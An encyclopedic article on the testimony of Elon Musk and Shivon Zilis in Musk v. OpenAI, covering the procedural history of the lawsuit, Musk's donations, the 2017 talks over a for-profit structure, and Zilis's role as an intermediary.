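# Elon Musk's and Shivon Zilis's testimony in Musk v. OpenAI

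## The lawsuit and its two witnesses

*Musk v. OpenAI* is the common name for *Musk v. Altman*, a civil case (number 4:24-cv-04722) in the federal district court for Northern California. Elon Musk, the chief executive of Tesla, co-founded OpenAI, which later made ChatGPT, and was one of its largest early donors. In 2024 he sued OpenAI, its chief executive Sam Altman and its president Greg Brockman, alleging that they took his money for a charity and then turned the charity into a business. The case went to trial in Oakland in April 2026. Musk lost in May, when the jury found that he had sued too late and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted that finding, as OPB reported in *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026).

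Much of the evidence concerned emails and conversations from 2015 to 2018, and the participants had to explain under oath what they had meant. Musk testified first. Shivon Zilis, who worked for Musk and sat on OpenAI's board, testified the following week.

### The people and the nonprofit

In her January 2026 *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*, Gonzalez Rogers wrote that Musk, Altman, Brockman and the AI researcher Ilya Sutskever founded OpenAI, Inc. in December 2015. OpenAI is usually said to have eleven co-founders, but the arguments that mattered to the case were among these four. They wanted "someone other than Google" to develop artificial general intelligence, or AGI, meaning AI that matches or outperforms people at most valuable work, and they chose a nonprofit to do it. Its founding papers committed it to funding AI research for the public benefit and barred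 running it for anyone's private gain. The papers also committed it to try to open-source its technology "when applicable", which gave OpenAI considerable discretion over when to do so.

Musk and Altman were OpenAI's first co-chairs. Musk gave about $38 million, by the judge's count, and left the board in February 2018. Brockman was OpenAI's chief technology officer for a time. Sutskever and Brockman both took part in the 2017 talks about OpenAI's future, though Musk never sued Sutskever. In March 2019, OpenAI announced a for-profit subsidiary that limited investors' returns, and that July Microsoft agreed to invest $1 billion. The lawsuit is about this move to a for-profit structure and the larger deals that followed.

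Zilis had ties to both sides. In August 2017 she emailed Musk the corporate structure that Altman and Brockman were proposing. When Musk threatened that September to stop funding OpenAI, both men told her that they were happy to keep the nonprofit, and she passed Brockman's assurance on to Musk. The judge described her as "an OpenAI board member and Musk employee", but she was not yet on the board in 2017. She served on it from 2020 to 2023. Fortune (2025) reported that she had helped run several of Musk's businesses. *Musk escalates OpenAI lawsuit* (Crowley, 2024) identified her as a former project director at Tesla and then an executive at Neuralink, Musk's brain-implant company.

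### From 26 claims to two

Musk first sued in California state court in San Francisco on February 29, 2024. He alleged that OpenAI's closeness to Microsoft had undermined its mission of creating open-source technology, according to Bloomberg's *Musk Sues OpenAI, Altman for Breaching Founding Mission* (2024). He dropped that suit within months and sued again in federal court on August 5, 2024.

The federal case began with 15 claims. On November 14 Musk's lawyers filed a 107-page amended complaint with 26 claims, as Claims Journal reported in *Musk Escalates Altman Legal Feud, Casting OpenAI as Monopolist* (2024). Eight of the claims concerned competition law and two alleged racketeering. The complaint added new defendants, including Microsoft, and two new plaintiffs, Zilis and xAI, the OpenAI competitor that Musk had started in 2023.

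Two weeks later Musk asked for a preliminary injunction, a court order that would have blocked OpenAI's planned conversion to a for-profit during the case. Gonzalez Rogers refused in March 2025. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2025) found that no contract or gift document with terms existed. Musk had emails, some of which showed Altman and Brockman describing charitable aims or reassuring him when he was upset. OpenAI had evidence that Musk himself had considered turning it into a for-profit. Gonzalez Rogers called his chance of proving a charitable trust a "toss-up" and offered him an early trial on the question.

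In April 2025 Gonzalez Rogers split the case into two phases, with claims about Musk's donations first and most of the rest, including the antitrust claims, later. In *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motions to Dismiss* (Gonzalez Rogers, 2025), she then dismissed the claim for breach of an express contract because scattered emails did not amount to one. She also dismissed a false-advertising claim under California law. Musk said OpenAI's public statements had misled him, but his own exhibits showed that he had helped write the ones from December 2015.

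By October 2025, four claims against OpenAI remained in the first phase: breach of charitable trust, unjust enrichment, fraud and constructive fraud (roughly, a breach of a duty of trust that misleads someone who relied on it). OpenAI asked for summary judgment on all four, which a judge grants without a trial when the important facts are not in dispute. Gonzalez Rogers denied the request in January 2026.

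Musk then cut the case himself. On April 24, 2026, three days before jury selection, the judge let him drop both fraud claims in order to "streamline" the trial, as Mekelburg and Burnson (2026) reported in *Musk drops fraud claims against OpenAI, Altman ahead of trial*. Two claims against OpenAI went to the jury:

- **Breach of charitable trust** is the claim that money given for a charitable purpose went to something else. The person suing has to show that the donor intended to create a trust, that there was property to put in it, and that it had a charitable purpose. OpenAI's main attack was on the last part. Its lawyers argued that Musk had never attached a specific purpose to his gifts.
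- **Unjust enrichment** is the claim that someone received a benefit at another person's expense and unfairly kept it.

Dropping the fraud claims made Musk's task easier in one respect, because he no longer had to prove that Altman and Brockman knew their promises were false when they made them. People can breach a charitable trust even if they originally intended to keep their promises.

Three claims reached the jury, although popular summaries say the original 26 were reduced to two. According to Field (2026), the third was that Microsoft aided and abetted the breach of trust, and it failed along with the claim it depended on. The complaint Musk's lawyers filed in May 2025 still included the antitrust claims, which were left for the second phase.

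The nine jurors formed an advisory jury, whose findings guide the judge but do not bind her. They heard the evidence on whether OpenAI had done anything wrong, but Gonzalez Rogers kept the final decision on that. She alone would have decided what OpenAI had to pay or change.

### Zilis as a plaintiff

Zilis helped bring the case as well as testifying in it. Toberoff and Parkkinen's *Verified First Amended Complaint* (2024), the 26-claim version written by Musk's lawyers, names her as a plaintiff "derivatively on behalf of OpenAI, Inc." In a derivative claim, a member or director of an organization sues in its name and anything won goes to the organization, so Zilis was asking for nothing for herself. She and Musk brought three such claims, accusing Altman and Brockman of self-dealing and of breaching their duties to the nonprofit, and accusing Microsoft and OpenAI's for-profit companies of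 helping with the breach.

The difficulty was standing, the legal right to bring a claim. California lets only the attorney general and certain others sue over self-dealing at a charity. A member, director or officer of the charity can sue if the attorney general is also a party. A private person can sue on the state's behalf with the attorney general's permission, which is called "relator status".

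Musk and Zilis tried two of these routes at once. They argued that they qualified as members of OpenAI, and they applied to California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, for relator status. Their lawyers also named Bonta as a defendant because the law required him to be in the case and he had not agreed to join as a plaintiff.

Neither route worked. In March 2025 the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California held that former members lack standing to bring derivative claims. Musk's membership had ended when he resigned in 2018, and his lawyers dated Zilis's from March 2019 to March 2023. The ruling ended the self-dealing claim while the application to Bonta was still pending. Bonta rejected the application in a decision served on April 14, which OpenAI's lawyers filed with the court the next day in OpenAI's *Statement of Recent Decision* (2025). On May 1 the judge dismissed the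 other two derivative claims, also for lack of standing, and did not allow them to be amended.

The next version, Toberoff and Parkkinen's *Second Amended Complaint* (2025), filed on May 22, omits Zilis's name. In a footnote, the lawyers wrote that they had deleted the dismissed claims and parties, and they cited a precedent that preserves such claims for appeal. Zilis had been a named plaintiff for about six months, and by the time of the trial she was only a witness.

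Those six months are still relevant to how much weight to give Zilis's testimony. The complaint she joined attacked OpenAI's partnership with Microsoft, and Microsoft made two of its largest investments, in March 2021 and January 2023, while she was on the board. None of this makes her testimony untrue, but by late 2024 she had publicly taken Musk's side, whatever her position had been in 2017.

The derivative problem came up again just before the trial. In January 2026 Musk's lawyers had told the court that if he won, he wanted the OpenAI nonprofit to pay him more than $100 billion. On April 7 they changed the request. They now asked for the money to go to the nonprofit, for Altman and Brockman to lose their posts, and for the court to undo OpenAI's restructuring of October 2025. In a filing three days later, OpenAI (2026) called this a "legal ambush". Its lawyers pointed out that a derivative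 claim is one that seeks to recover money for the nonprofit, and that the judge had already ruled that Musk could not bring one. OpenAI was not a neutral source, but its account of the change quotes Musk's filings and his lawyer's answers in court.

### The two questions

Because there was no signed agreement, the case depended heavily on whom the jury believed. Gonzalez Rogers said in court that part of the case was "whether a jury believes the people who will testify" (Heath, 2026, *'Sideshow' concerns and billionaire dreams*).

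Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Won't Shake Musk's Fraud Suit Ahead of Trial, Judge Says* (2026) reports that, at a hearing on January 7, 2026, the judge said a jury must decide whether Altman told Musk, when they founded OpenAI, that it would not convert to a for-profit. Musk could testify directly about what Altman had said. Zilis could testify about the assurances of 2017, because she had relayed some of them.

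It also mattered when Musk knew that the promise was broken. The statute of limitations gave him three years to sue for breach of charitable trust, starting when he knew, or should have known, of the harm. He filed in August 2024, so his claim could fail if that was before August 2021. OpenAI twice asked the judge to end the case on this ground. The Daily Journal explained that she refused both times because Musk had offered a different timeline that put his claim inside the limit. Zilis's evidence was relevant because anything she passed on to Musk could help to date what he knew. She was on the board for part of the period in dispute, and the judge noted in her January order that people close to Musk had received information about OpenAI's plans.

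### When they testified, and how much of it is public

Before a trial, each side must hand over relevant documents, including private texts and notes. This stage, called discovery, produced most of the written evidence that the testimony can be checked against. Lawyers also take depositions, in which they question a witness under oath outside the courtroom and record the answers. If the witness tells a different story at trial, the other side can read the earlier answer back. Musk and Zilis each testified in a deposition and at trial.

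- **Musk's deposition** took place on video in September 2025. The court released the transcript in late February 2026, according to Particle.news' *Musk Deposition Alleges ChatGPT Was Tied to Suicides*.
- **Zilis's deposition** also dates from 2025.
- **Musk's trial testimony** ran from April 28 to April 30, 2026. OpenAI's lawyer William Savitt cross-examined him.
- **Zilis's trial testimony** began on May 6, 2026, as Luciano-Adams (2026) reported in *Musk Companion, Former OpenAI Board Member Shivon Zilis Testifies in OpenAI Trial*.

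The public record is more complete for the documents than for the depositions. Gonzalez Rogers quoted many of the 2017 emails in her orders, with exhibit numbers, and The Verge (2026) listed the trial exhibits as they became public, starting on April 29. The court unsealed thousands of pages of evidence in January 2026, but Heath noted that the depositions among them were partial. Lawyers generally attach the passages that help their own motion, so an answer can become public without the questions around it.

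Much of the trial testimony is known only through reporters who were in the courtroom, and they wrote down the sharpest moments. Bloomberg's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* reports that Musk told Savitt his questions were "designed to trick me". Ars Technica's *Elon Musk's 7 biggest stumbles on the stand at OpenAI trial* (2026) lists his worst moments. Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026) is mostly about how he presented himself. The quotations are probably accurate, and they are safe to use where several reporters give the same words. The reports are a much weaker guide to what a witness said the rest of the time, or to how far a later answer qualified an earlier one.

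## Musk's account of his donations, his bid for control and his departure, 2015–2018

### How much he gave

Musk gave OpenAI about $38 million in cash between 2016 and 2020. People have also cited figures of $1 billion, $100 million and $44.8 million.

The $1 billion announced at OpenAI's launch was a pledge. In 2015 Musk's co-founders proposed raising an initial $100 million. In its April 2025 counterclaims, OpenAI (2025) quoted Musk telling them to announce a "$1B funding commitment" instead and offering to "cover what anyone else doesn't provide". The launch announcement credited the pledge to OpenAI's donors as a group, but Musk's offer effectively made him its guarantor. On the stand he agreed that he had said he would commit "up to a billion dollars", according to The Verge's courtroom reporters Lopatto and Robertson (2026). In an email exchange that began in February 2016, he agreed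 to give much less, $20 million a year for three years, or $5 million a quarter.

The $100 million figure comes from a March 2023 post on X, in which Musk wrote that he had donated "~$100M". He said in his deposition that he "was mistaken", as PoweredbyAI's *Musk bashes OpenAI in deposition, saying ‘nobody committed suicide because of Grok’* (2026) reports. At trial he partly took that back. He told Savitt, OpenAI's lawyer, that his money and intangible contributions, such as his reputation, were together worth more than $100 million, as Ruwitch (2026) reported for NPR, although his post had said "donated". He gave the cash figure only after the judge told him to answer the question. According to Bloomberg, he said, "In strict monetary terms, I contributed $38 million."

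The $44.8 million figure comes from the complaint Musk's lawyers filed in May 2025, though some accounts attribute it to his deposition. Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity* (2025) had already put his donations at "over $44 million" that March. By January 2026 Gonzalez Rogers was using $38 million and citing a list of his contributions. An itemized list is better evidence than a complaint, and Musk used the lower figure under oath.

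The $38 million consisted mainly of office rent and quarterly gifts. In the *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*, the judge counted $12.7 million for OpenAI's rent from September 2016 to September 2020. The other $25 million or so came in five quarterly gifts of $5 million. Musk made the last of these in May 2017, according to his deposition. PBS's *Elon Musk tells his side of OpenAI's beginnings* dates the whole $38 million to before May 2017, but the rent payments continued for more than three years after that.

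Musk gave all of this money through intermediaries. He first used YC.org, a charity connected to the startup accelerator Y Combinator, because OpenAI did not yet have its own tax exemption. Later he used donor-advised funds at Vanguard and Fidelity. A donor to such a fund takes the tax deduction immediately, gives up ownership of the money and then advises the fund where to send it. OpenAI (2025) argued in its October 2025 motion for summary judgment that Musk had therefore made no cash donations to OpenAI. Gonzalez Rogers rejected the argument because the funds had sent the money where he advised.

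Musk also gave four Teslas, and his testimony about them conflicts with the documents. In July 2017, while he was discussing a for-profit company with Sutskever and Brockman, he offered cars to them and other early staff. In January 2018 Chris Clark, then OpenAI's chief operating officer, wrote to Musk acknowledging a gift of four Teslas worth about $250,000. Before trial both sides agreed that this was a contribution to OpenAI. When the judge asked Musk about it, he said he had bought the cars at full price and given them to individuals. His money manager, Jared Birchall, testified next, and the lawyers showed him Clark's letter.

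The quarterly gifts stopped before the founders' talks broke down. In late August 2017 Birchall told Musk that he had "held off" on the next $5 million, and Musk told him to keep holding it. Musk testified that he was losing faith in the team. He also testified that he "continued to donate over $10 million" after his co-founders reassured him, according to The Verge's *Live updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s court battle*. The amount is about right, but this money covered rent, and the quarterly gifts never resumed.

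Musk's explanation for why the rent payments ended in 2020 also differs from the one in the documents. He testified that he stopped because he no longer trusted Altman after Microsoft got an exclusive license to OpenAI's GPT-3 model, according to Courthouse News' *Musk testimony continues in OpenAI fight*. But in July 2020 Clark had told Birchall that OpenAI's for-profit company would take over the rent, and had suggested a final donation of $570,000. Musk made his last payment on September 14. He may well have lost trust in Altman that autumn, but OpenAI had already arranged to cover the rent without him.

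### No written terms

Savitt asked Musk whether a lawyer had set conditions on his gifts. Musk said no and acknowledged that there was no contract. Bloomberg Law's *Musk Says No Contract Dictating His Early Donation to OpenAI* (2026) reports that he had relied on OpenAI's founding mission and corporate charter. "If you make a nonprofit, it's a nonprofit," he said. "What more do you need to know?"

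In his deposition, Musk said the terms were that OpenAI would be open source and remain a nonprofit. Those terms are compatible with the lack of a written contract, because a donor can give money for a particular purpose without signing one. The harder problem for Musk was what "remain a nonprofit" ruled out, since a nonprofit can own a for-profit company, and he testified that he had no objection to a for-profit arm with capped returns that served the nonprofit. His complaint therefore depended on how far OpenAI had moved toward operating for profit, which is difficult to settle without written terms.

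Musk knew that terms mattered when someone else was the donor. In August 2016, while Altman was negotiating a donation of computing power from Microsoft, Musk asked to see the conditions. "Gifts are only as good as the T&C," he wrote in an email listed in The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026).

The lawyers took Birchall through a summary of about 60 donations, and he testified that he had helped carry out all of them at Musk's direction. One grant from mid-2016 was for the "OpenAI Artificial Intelligence Research Program". The monthly payments from 2017 to 2020, which probably include the rent, were for "general support". That label helped OpenAI because a gift can create a trust if it is for something specific, such as medical research, but not if it is for a charity's general purposes. OpenAI's lawyers also pointed to tax filings that reported no restricted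 donations.

Every witness was asked to name a specific restriction on Musk's gifts, and none did, according to a TechCrunch passage quoted by Reece (2026). The witnesses included Birchall, Zilis and Musk's chief of staff, Sam Teller, all of whom should have known if Musk had attached conditions beyond the charter.

### The talks on a for-profit

Musk had doubts about the nonprofit from the beginning. In November 2015, before OpenAI existed, he told Altman that it was "probably better to have a standard C corp with a parallel nonprofit" (a C corp is an ordinary company with shareholders). In December 2016 he wrote to colleagues at Neuralink that the nonprofit "might, in hindsight, have been the wrong move", because OpenAI lacked urgency and Google's DeepMind was moving fast. On the stand he described this as speculation.

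The founders took up the question seriously in mid-2017. In July Musk wrote that China would do whatever it took to get OpenAI's technology, and that this was "maybe another reason to change course". Brockman replied with a plan for OpenAI to stay a research nonprofit through 2017 and add a for-profit for research and hardware in 2018. Musk did not object, and he later testified that a for-profit "in service to the non-profit" would not have broken any promise. In August OpenAI's software beat one of the world's best players at the video game Dota 2, and Musk said it was time for the next step.

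By late summer the founders broadly agreed on having a for-profit but disagreed about who would control it. OpenAI says in its counterclaims that Musk demanded to be chief executive, own a majority of the shares and control the board. He wrote that he "would unequivocally have initial control of the company", but that "this will change quickly".

Sutskever had suggested giving Musk three seats on the board and himself, Altman and Brockman one each, which would have let the three of them block Musk. Musk wanted four seats, which would have been a majority of the first seven but only a third of the 12-person board he was aiming for. He testified that new investors would insist on seats and dilute his shareholding, so he would have had to give up control over time. He called having control at the start "standard practice".

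Musk also told the jury that he wanted control because he had to be sure the company took the right direction and because he "was providing almost all the money", the television station KION reported. He was the main donor, but "almost all" is too strong. According to Brockman's notes from November 2017, Musk put his own share of the cash at 70%. From 2016 to 2020, he gave under a third of the $133.2 million in donations shown in OpenAI's tax filings.

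Altman gave the jury a different account of the same talks. He said Musk had promised that his control would be temporary but would not sign a contract saying so, according to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026). Altman testified that when the others asked what would happen to that control if Musk died, Musk said maybe he should pass it to his children. Local News Matters (2026) reported that Altman did not believe Musk would give up power. OpenAI also claims Musk said he needed most of the shares because he wanted $80 billion for a city on Mars. Altman and OpenAI had an obvious interest in attributing the remarks about his children and Mars to Musk.

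There is better evidence that the co-founders wanted a written limit. In August 2017 Zilis sent Musk a summary of her meeting with Brockman and Sutskever. She wrote that their one non-negotiable demand was an "ironclad" agreement to spread power after two or three years. Musk replied that this was "very annoying" and told her to encourage them to go and start a company.

Musk's main complaint was that his co-founders "had gone back on what they had agreed on previously". He had some basis for this. That September, Birchall sent him a table of proposed shareholdings that gave Musk 51.20% and Altman, Brockman and Sutskever 11.01% each, and described it as the version "Ilya and Greg are proposing". They seem to have been willing to let him have the majority. But they had objected to his having lasting control since at least August, so he had no reason to be surprised when they objected again.

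### One call, quoted two ways

That September, Musk discussed the new company on a call with Brockman and Sutskever. Musk's lawyers quoted notes of the call in a court filing, writing that he had insisted OpenAI remain "essentially [a] philanthropic endeavor". OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (January 2026) published a longer passage from the notes. According to the notes, Musk said they had to work out how to "transition from non-profit to something which is essentially philanthropic endeavor", and that it might be a "B-corp or C-corp or something". The founders used "B-corp" to mean a for-profit company with a stated public purpose.

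The lawyers' version, which introduced the verb "remain", makes Musk sound as if he was defending the nonprofit, when he was describing what would come after it. Their reading also appears in the January order, where the judge wrote that Musk "insisted throughout those discussions that OpenAI remain a 'philanthropic endeavor'".

OpenAI's commentary on the notes, in turn, overstates what they show. It says Musk agreed to "the exact structure OpenAI has today" and credits Sutskever with the idea of tying the for-profit to OpenAI's mission. In the notes, Musk says only that the nonprofit should "still exist in some form", and he brings up the philanthropic purpose before Sutskever says anything. He also calls keeping the "moral high ground" vital. The call shows that Musk wanted a for-profit with a public purpose, but not how much of today's OpenAI he would have accepted.

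He ended the call by promising to get the B-corp "under way". On September 15 Birchall registered a public benefit corporation in Delaware called Open Artificial Intelligence Technologies, Inc. Musk acknowledged at trial ordering the paperwork but said the company "turned out not to be" needed, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Musk Recounts Losing Trust in Motives of OpenAI’s Other Leaders*.

### The "final straw"

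Within days, Sutskever and Brockman emailed Musk and Altman. They told Musk that the proposed structure gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". He had said he did not want this, they wrote, but the negotiation had shown them that control was very important to him. They said that OpenAI's goal was to avoid an "AGI dictatorship" and that it was a bad idea to create a structure in which he "could become a dictator" if he chose. They also had doubts about Altman, and asked why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him.

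On September 20, Musk replied, "Guys, I've had enough. This is the final straw." He told them to "go do something on your own or continue with OpenAI as a nonprofit" and said he would stop funding OpenAI until they made "a firm commitment to stay". His quarterly donations had already been on hold for weeks.

KION quoted the email as demanding a commitment "to stay nonprofit", but in the version the judge reproduced, the sentence stops at "stay". Musk may have meant that OpenAI should stay a nonprofit or that Brockman and Sutskever should not leave, and he could easily have meant both. The sentence before supports the first reading. The second is consistent with OpenAI's account that the terms Zilis brought the two men in October included a promise not to quit for a time.

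Musk told the jury that his co-founders really wanted a for-profit in which they had "as much shareholder ownership as possible". Their email suggests otherwise, because Brockman and Sutskever offered in it to give up equity and make themselves "easily firable" if Musk would work with them. Brockman's private notes from that September fit Musk's claim better. He wrote, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" and added that accepting Musk's terms would ruin both their ability to choose and "the economics". The notes suggest he was concerned about both money and Musk's control.

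Altman replied to Musk the next day that he was still "enthusiastic about the non-profit structure!" At trial, Altman testified that neither he nor the others had ever promised to rule out a for-profit subsidiary. His email contains no such promise, but Musk had just made his funding conditional on a commitment and could reasonably have taken the reply as encouragement.

Brockman's notes from November 6 helped Musk more than most of his own testimony. Brockman wrote that he and Sutskever "truly want the b-corp". He also wrote that they could not say they were committed to the nonprofit, because if they converted three months later "then it was a lie". OpenAI says Musk was demanding a commitment and they were deciding not to make one they might break. The longer extract supports this, since Brockman then drafts a more honest answer, that they had concerns and wanted to see how fundraising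 went. But in September he had sent Musk word that he would like to continue with the nonprofit. He also predicted that Musk's story would "correctly be that we weren't honest with him in the end". Gonzalez Rogers thought a jury could read the notes as evidence of an intent to deceive.

### Tesla and the exit

In early 2017 Musk asked OpenAI to send people to help fix Tesla's driver-assistance system, Autopilot. According to OpenAI, Brockman, Sutskever and the researchers Scott Gray and Andrej Karpathy spent significant time on it. Tesla did not reimburse the nonprofit, according to a person familiar with the episode cited in *Elon Musk said Sam Altman ‘stole’ a non-profit* (2026). In June Musk hired Karpathy for Tesla. He later testified that Karpathy had already decided to leave OpenAI. Musk wrote at the time that the "OpenAI guys are gonna want to kill me, but it had to be done".

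OpenAI says Musk began pressing for a merger with Tesla in late 2017. He told his co-founders it was a happy accident that the for-profit had fallen through, since it could never have raised enough money. In November Brockman wrote that they would have preferred the B-corp but "prefer the non-profit to tesla". OpenAI says that in mid-January 2018 Musk backed a different plan, to raise $10 billion by selling a new cryptocurrency to the public. He had rejected it by the end of the month.

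He explained why in an email to his co-founders. "OpenAI is on a path of certain failure relative to Google," he wrote. The only solutions he could see were a major expansion of OpenAI, with far more donations and a stronger board, or a major expansion of AI work at Tesla, or perhaps both. If nothing changed, he said, his own involvement would drop "to near zero".

Musk forwarded the exchange to Karpathy, who replied that the most promising option was for OpenAI to "attach to Tesla as its cash cow". OpenAI's researchers would help Tesla finish a self-driving system in two or three years, and the extra car and truck sales would pay for AI research. Musk sent the reply to Brockman and Sutskever, saying that Karpathy was right and that Tesla was "the only path that could even hope to hold a candle to Google". The judge's order and OpenAI's counterclaims both attribute the "cash cow" phrase to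 Musk, although Karpathy wrote it.

At trial, Savitt confronted Musk with his deposition, in which Musk had said that he discussed merging OpenAI and Tesla. That proposal is harder to reconcile with his case than the 2017 talks are. Musk told the jury that he did not object to for-profit AI companies, only to turning a nonprofit into one. A B-corp alongside a surviving nonprofit could arguably fit that position, but it is difficult to see how absorbing OpenAI into a carmaker with public shareholders would have done so.

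His co-founders refused, and Musk resigned from the board. Gonzalez Rogers gave the date as February 20, 2018, while OpenAI's lawyers said the resignation took effect on February 21. Musk testified that he had become "uncomfortable by degrees" with OpenAI's direction, but his 2018 writing was mostly about money and competition. That November, he told Gabe Newell, co-founder of the video game company Valve, by email that he had "lost confidence" that OpenAI could find the resources to counter Google and had decided to try through Tesla instead. Musk may have both mistrusted OpenAI and doubted its prospects, but the email supports OpenAI's account that he left because he thought it would fail.

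OpenAI adds that Musk urged its staff as he left to raise billions of dollars however they could. Its 2026 post also says he gave them a "0% chance" without that money. He did write something close to this, but in December 2018, ten months after he left. He was referring to OpenAI's chances of being relevant compared with Google "without a dramatic change in execution and resources".

At trial, Musk's lawyer asked him whether he had seriously recruited anyone from OpenAI to Tesla besides Karpathy, and Musk said, "I don't think so." Around the time he left OpenAI, he had texted Zilis that "we are going to actively try to move three or four people" to Tesla. OpenAI says he tried and failed. Around that time he also agreed to keep donating to OpenAI and advising it, and he paid just under $10 million toward its rent over the next three years.

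## Zilis between Musk and OpenAI, 2016–2023

### Adviser and go-between

Zilis was a venture capitalist specializing in AI when she began advising OpenAI in 2016. Brockman, a friend since 2013, had offered her the job of chief operating officer. According to Local News Matters, she told the jury that she saw no point in the job while OpenAI had no products and had instead offered to work ten hours a week for free. She met Musk through OpenAI, and by 2017 she was working for him.

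Musk testified that Zilis was a senior adviser and "chief of staff", according to a CNN profile by Hadas Gold in Wang's *Musk v. Altman live updates* (2026). Zilis denied being chief of staff. She said she worked on his "entire AI portfolio: Tesla, Neuralink, and OpenAI", as reported in Lopatto's *Musk’s biggest loyalist became his biggest liability* (2026). Her description of OpenAI as part of Musk's portfolio matters more than her title. Musk was OpenAI's co-chair and main donor, but it was a charity, and she was advising it while working for him.

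The other founders knew this and used her to reach him. According to Luciano-Adams, she testified that they "were kind of bad at speaking to each other sometimes" and relied on her to raise difficult subjects when Musk had time to think. In text messages that OpenAI (2024) published, she asked Brockman on July 13, 2017 how a meeting with Musk had gone. He replied that Musk thought a nonprofit was "def the right one early on, may not be the right one now", and that he and Sutskever agreed. He added that Musk was going to ask someone for a donation, and she replied, "Will try to work it for ya."

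### Her notes on the 2017 talks

Lopatto called Zilis's notes the most important evidence in the trial, ahead of Brockman's diary. Brockman wrote for himself, but Zilis often wrote to Musk or his staff, so her notes also show what Musk's side had heard at the time.

The fullest account of Brockman's and Sutskever's positions is the summary Zilis emailed Musk on August 28, 2017, which *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* reproduces. It covers their demand for an "ironclad" limit on Musk's control, how much time he would spend on the company, how to divide the shares and how much money to raise. They would accept Musk having more control if he put in more time, but not if he put in less. Brockman still favored equal shares. Both wanted to raise much more than $100 million, because they thought the data center alone would cost that much.

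Zilis told Musk that she was "not advocating for any of this". She then listed terms that she thought would satisfy the two men:

- Musk could have nearly full control if he worked on the company for 5 to 10 hours a week.
- A broader group could overrule him in extreme cases.
- His control would drop to a minority after two or three years, whatever happened to his co-founders.
- The company would start by raising between $200 million and $1 billion.
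- Brockman and Sutskever would each get somewhat more than a tenth of Musk's stake.

This looks like honest mediation, although Zilis had told Musk that she disagreed with Brockman about equal shares. She was less neutral with Musk's staff. She wrote to Birchall that the co-founders would not go ahead without a guarantee that Musk's control would end. "You and I can argue that's stupid all we want", she added, but they were "holding firm on it".

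She also knew things that OpenAI's leaders did not. On August 20 she wrote that OpenAI would probably realize that week that its next $5 million was, "albeit correctly, on hold". She was not sure how this would affect the negotiations, but she expected a "big psychological impact" on the people at OpenAI. By Lopatto's account, Musk did not tell Brockman and Sutskever until September 1. At another point he seems to have suggested putting Zilis, Birchall and Teller, his chief of staff, on OpenAI's board, which would have given him control of the nonprofit. Zilis told Teller that she had not shared this with the OpenAI team. An employee would normally keep her employer's negotiating plans to herself, but OpenAI's leaders were also treating her as their own adviser.

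Brockman probably wrote one message that OpenAI has attributed to Zilis and used against Musk. In its 2024 post, OpenAI wrote that Zilis told Brockman on September 4 that Musk sounded "fairly non-negotiable" about owning 50 to 60% of the company. The email archive attributes the line to Brockman, which makes more sense because Zilis was asking the questions in that exchange and he was answering them. The line is still evidence of what Musk wanted, but it comes from someone he later sued, not his own employee.

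### The September assurances and the October terms

The most useful document for Musk's side was an email Zilis wrote on September 22, two days after he threatened to stop funding OpenAI. She wrote that Brockman and Sutskever "would like to continue with the non-profit structure". Gonzalez Rogers cited the email when she sent the case to trial, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk*. On the evening of September 22, Zilis also passed on Altman's position: "Great with keeping non-profit and continuing to support it." She added that almost everyone at OpenAI had heard that the for-profit was not happening.

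Musk could reasonably conclude from these emails that all three men had chosen the nonprofit. But Zilis also told him that Brockman and Sutskever knew they "would need to provide a guarantee" that they would not leave to do something else. Altman was taking ten days away to decide how much he trusted them and how much time he wanted to give OpenAI. He was also unsure that donations could pay for it. Brockman and Sutskever believed they could raise hundreds of millions of dollars, while Altman saw a definite path only to tens of millions.

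In early October Zilis told Brockman and Sutskever what Musk required before he would accept that they had committed to the nonprofit. According to OpenAI's January 2026 post, he wanted two more board seats, a promise that they would not quit for some time, and a non-solicit agreement, which would stop them from recruiting OpenAI's staff if they left. At trial, OpenAI's lawyer Sarah Eddy said the promise not to quit was for two years. She questioned Zilis about evidence that the two men never agreed to the terms. OpenAI says they doubted that a nonprofit could raise enough money and feared that Musk could start a competitor while they were bound to the nonprofit.

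As OpenAI describes them, these terms would have strengthened Musk's position on the board and kept the team in place, but none would have ruled out a for-profit. OpenAI also says Zilis told the two men that Musk might still do a B-corp with them, though not for another six to nine months. If so, he was not asking for a permanent nonprofit. OpenAI cites no message from Zilis to support this account, but Brockman's November notes record her asking him how he was going to "raise the billions in the non-profit".

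By November she was proposing strategies to Musk as well as carrying messages. To save him time, she emailed him a list of ideas, including three for developing AGI at Tesla: making OpenAI a public benefit corporation owned by Tesla, recruiting Altman to lead Tesla's AI work, and hiring Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind. She testified that offering Altman a seat on Tesla's board was "on the table" around then, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk Weighed Offering Altman Tesla Board Seat, Jury Told* (2026). She said the plan for an AGI lab at Tesla "just never got legs".

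### "Close and friendly"

When Musk left the board in February 2018, Zilis texted him asking whether to "stay close and friendly to OpenAI to keep info flowing or begin to disassociate". She wrote that the "trust game" was about to get tricky and that she wanted guidance on "how to do right by you". Musk told her to stay close and friendly. He also said he would try to bring three or four people from OpenAI to Tesla, and that more would join over time but "we won't actively recruit them". The same day, she suggested that he might be able to get Sutskever.

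Zilis told the jury that she had been asking whether Musk, "in his heart of hearts", wanted to continue with OpenAI. She said he and the others were going through a "weird half breakup" in which they were still meeting, he was still donating, and they meant to stay friendly. Her account fairly describes early 2018, when Musk was still paying OpenAI's rent, but it does not explain the phrase "keep info flowing", which is about what she could do for Musk by staying.

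Zilis reported to Musk at least twice that spring. On March 25 she wrote that OpenAI had dropped the cryptocurrency sale and that Altman was now working on a way for four or five large companies to invest, with returns capped at 50 times their investment. She told Musk that he was still "technically on the board" and drafted a one-line resignation for him, effective February 20. The same email covered Tesla's AI recruiting.

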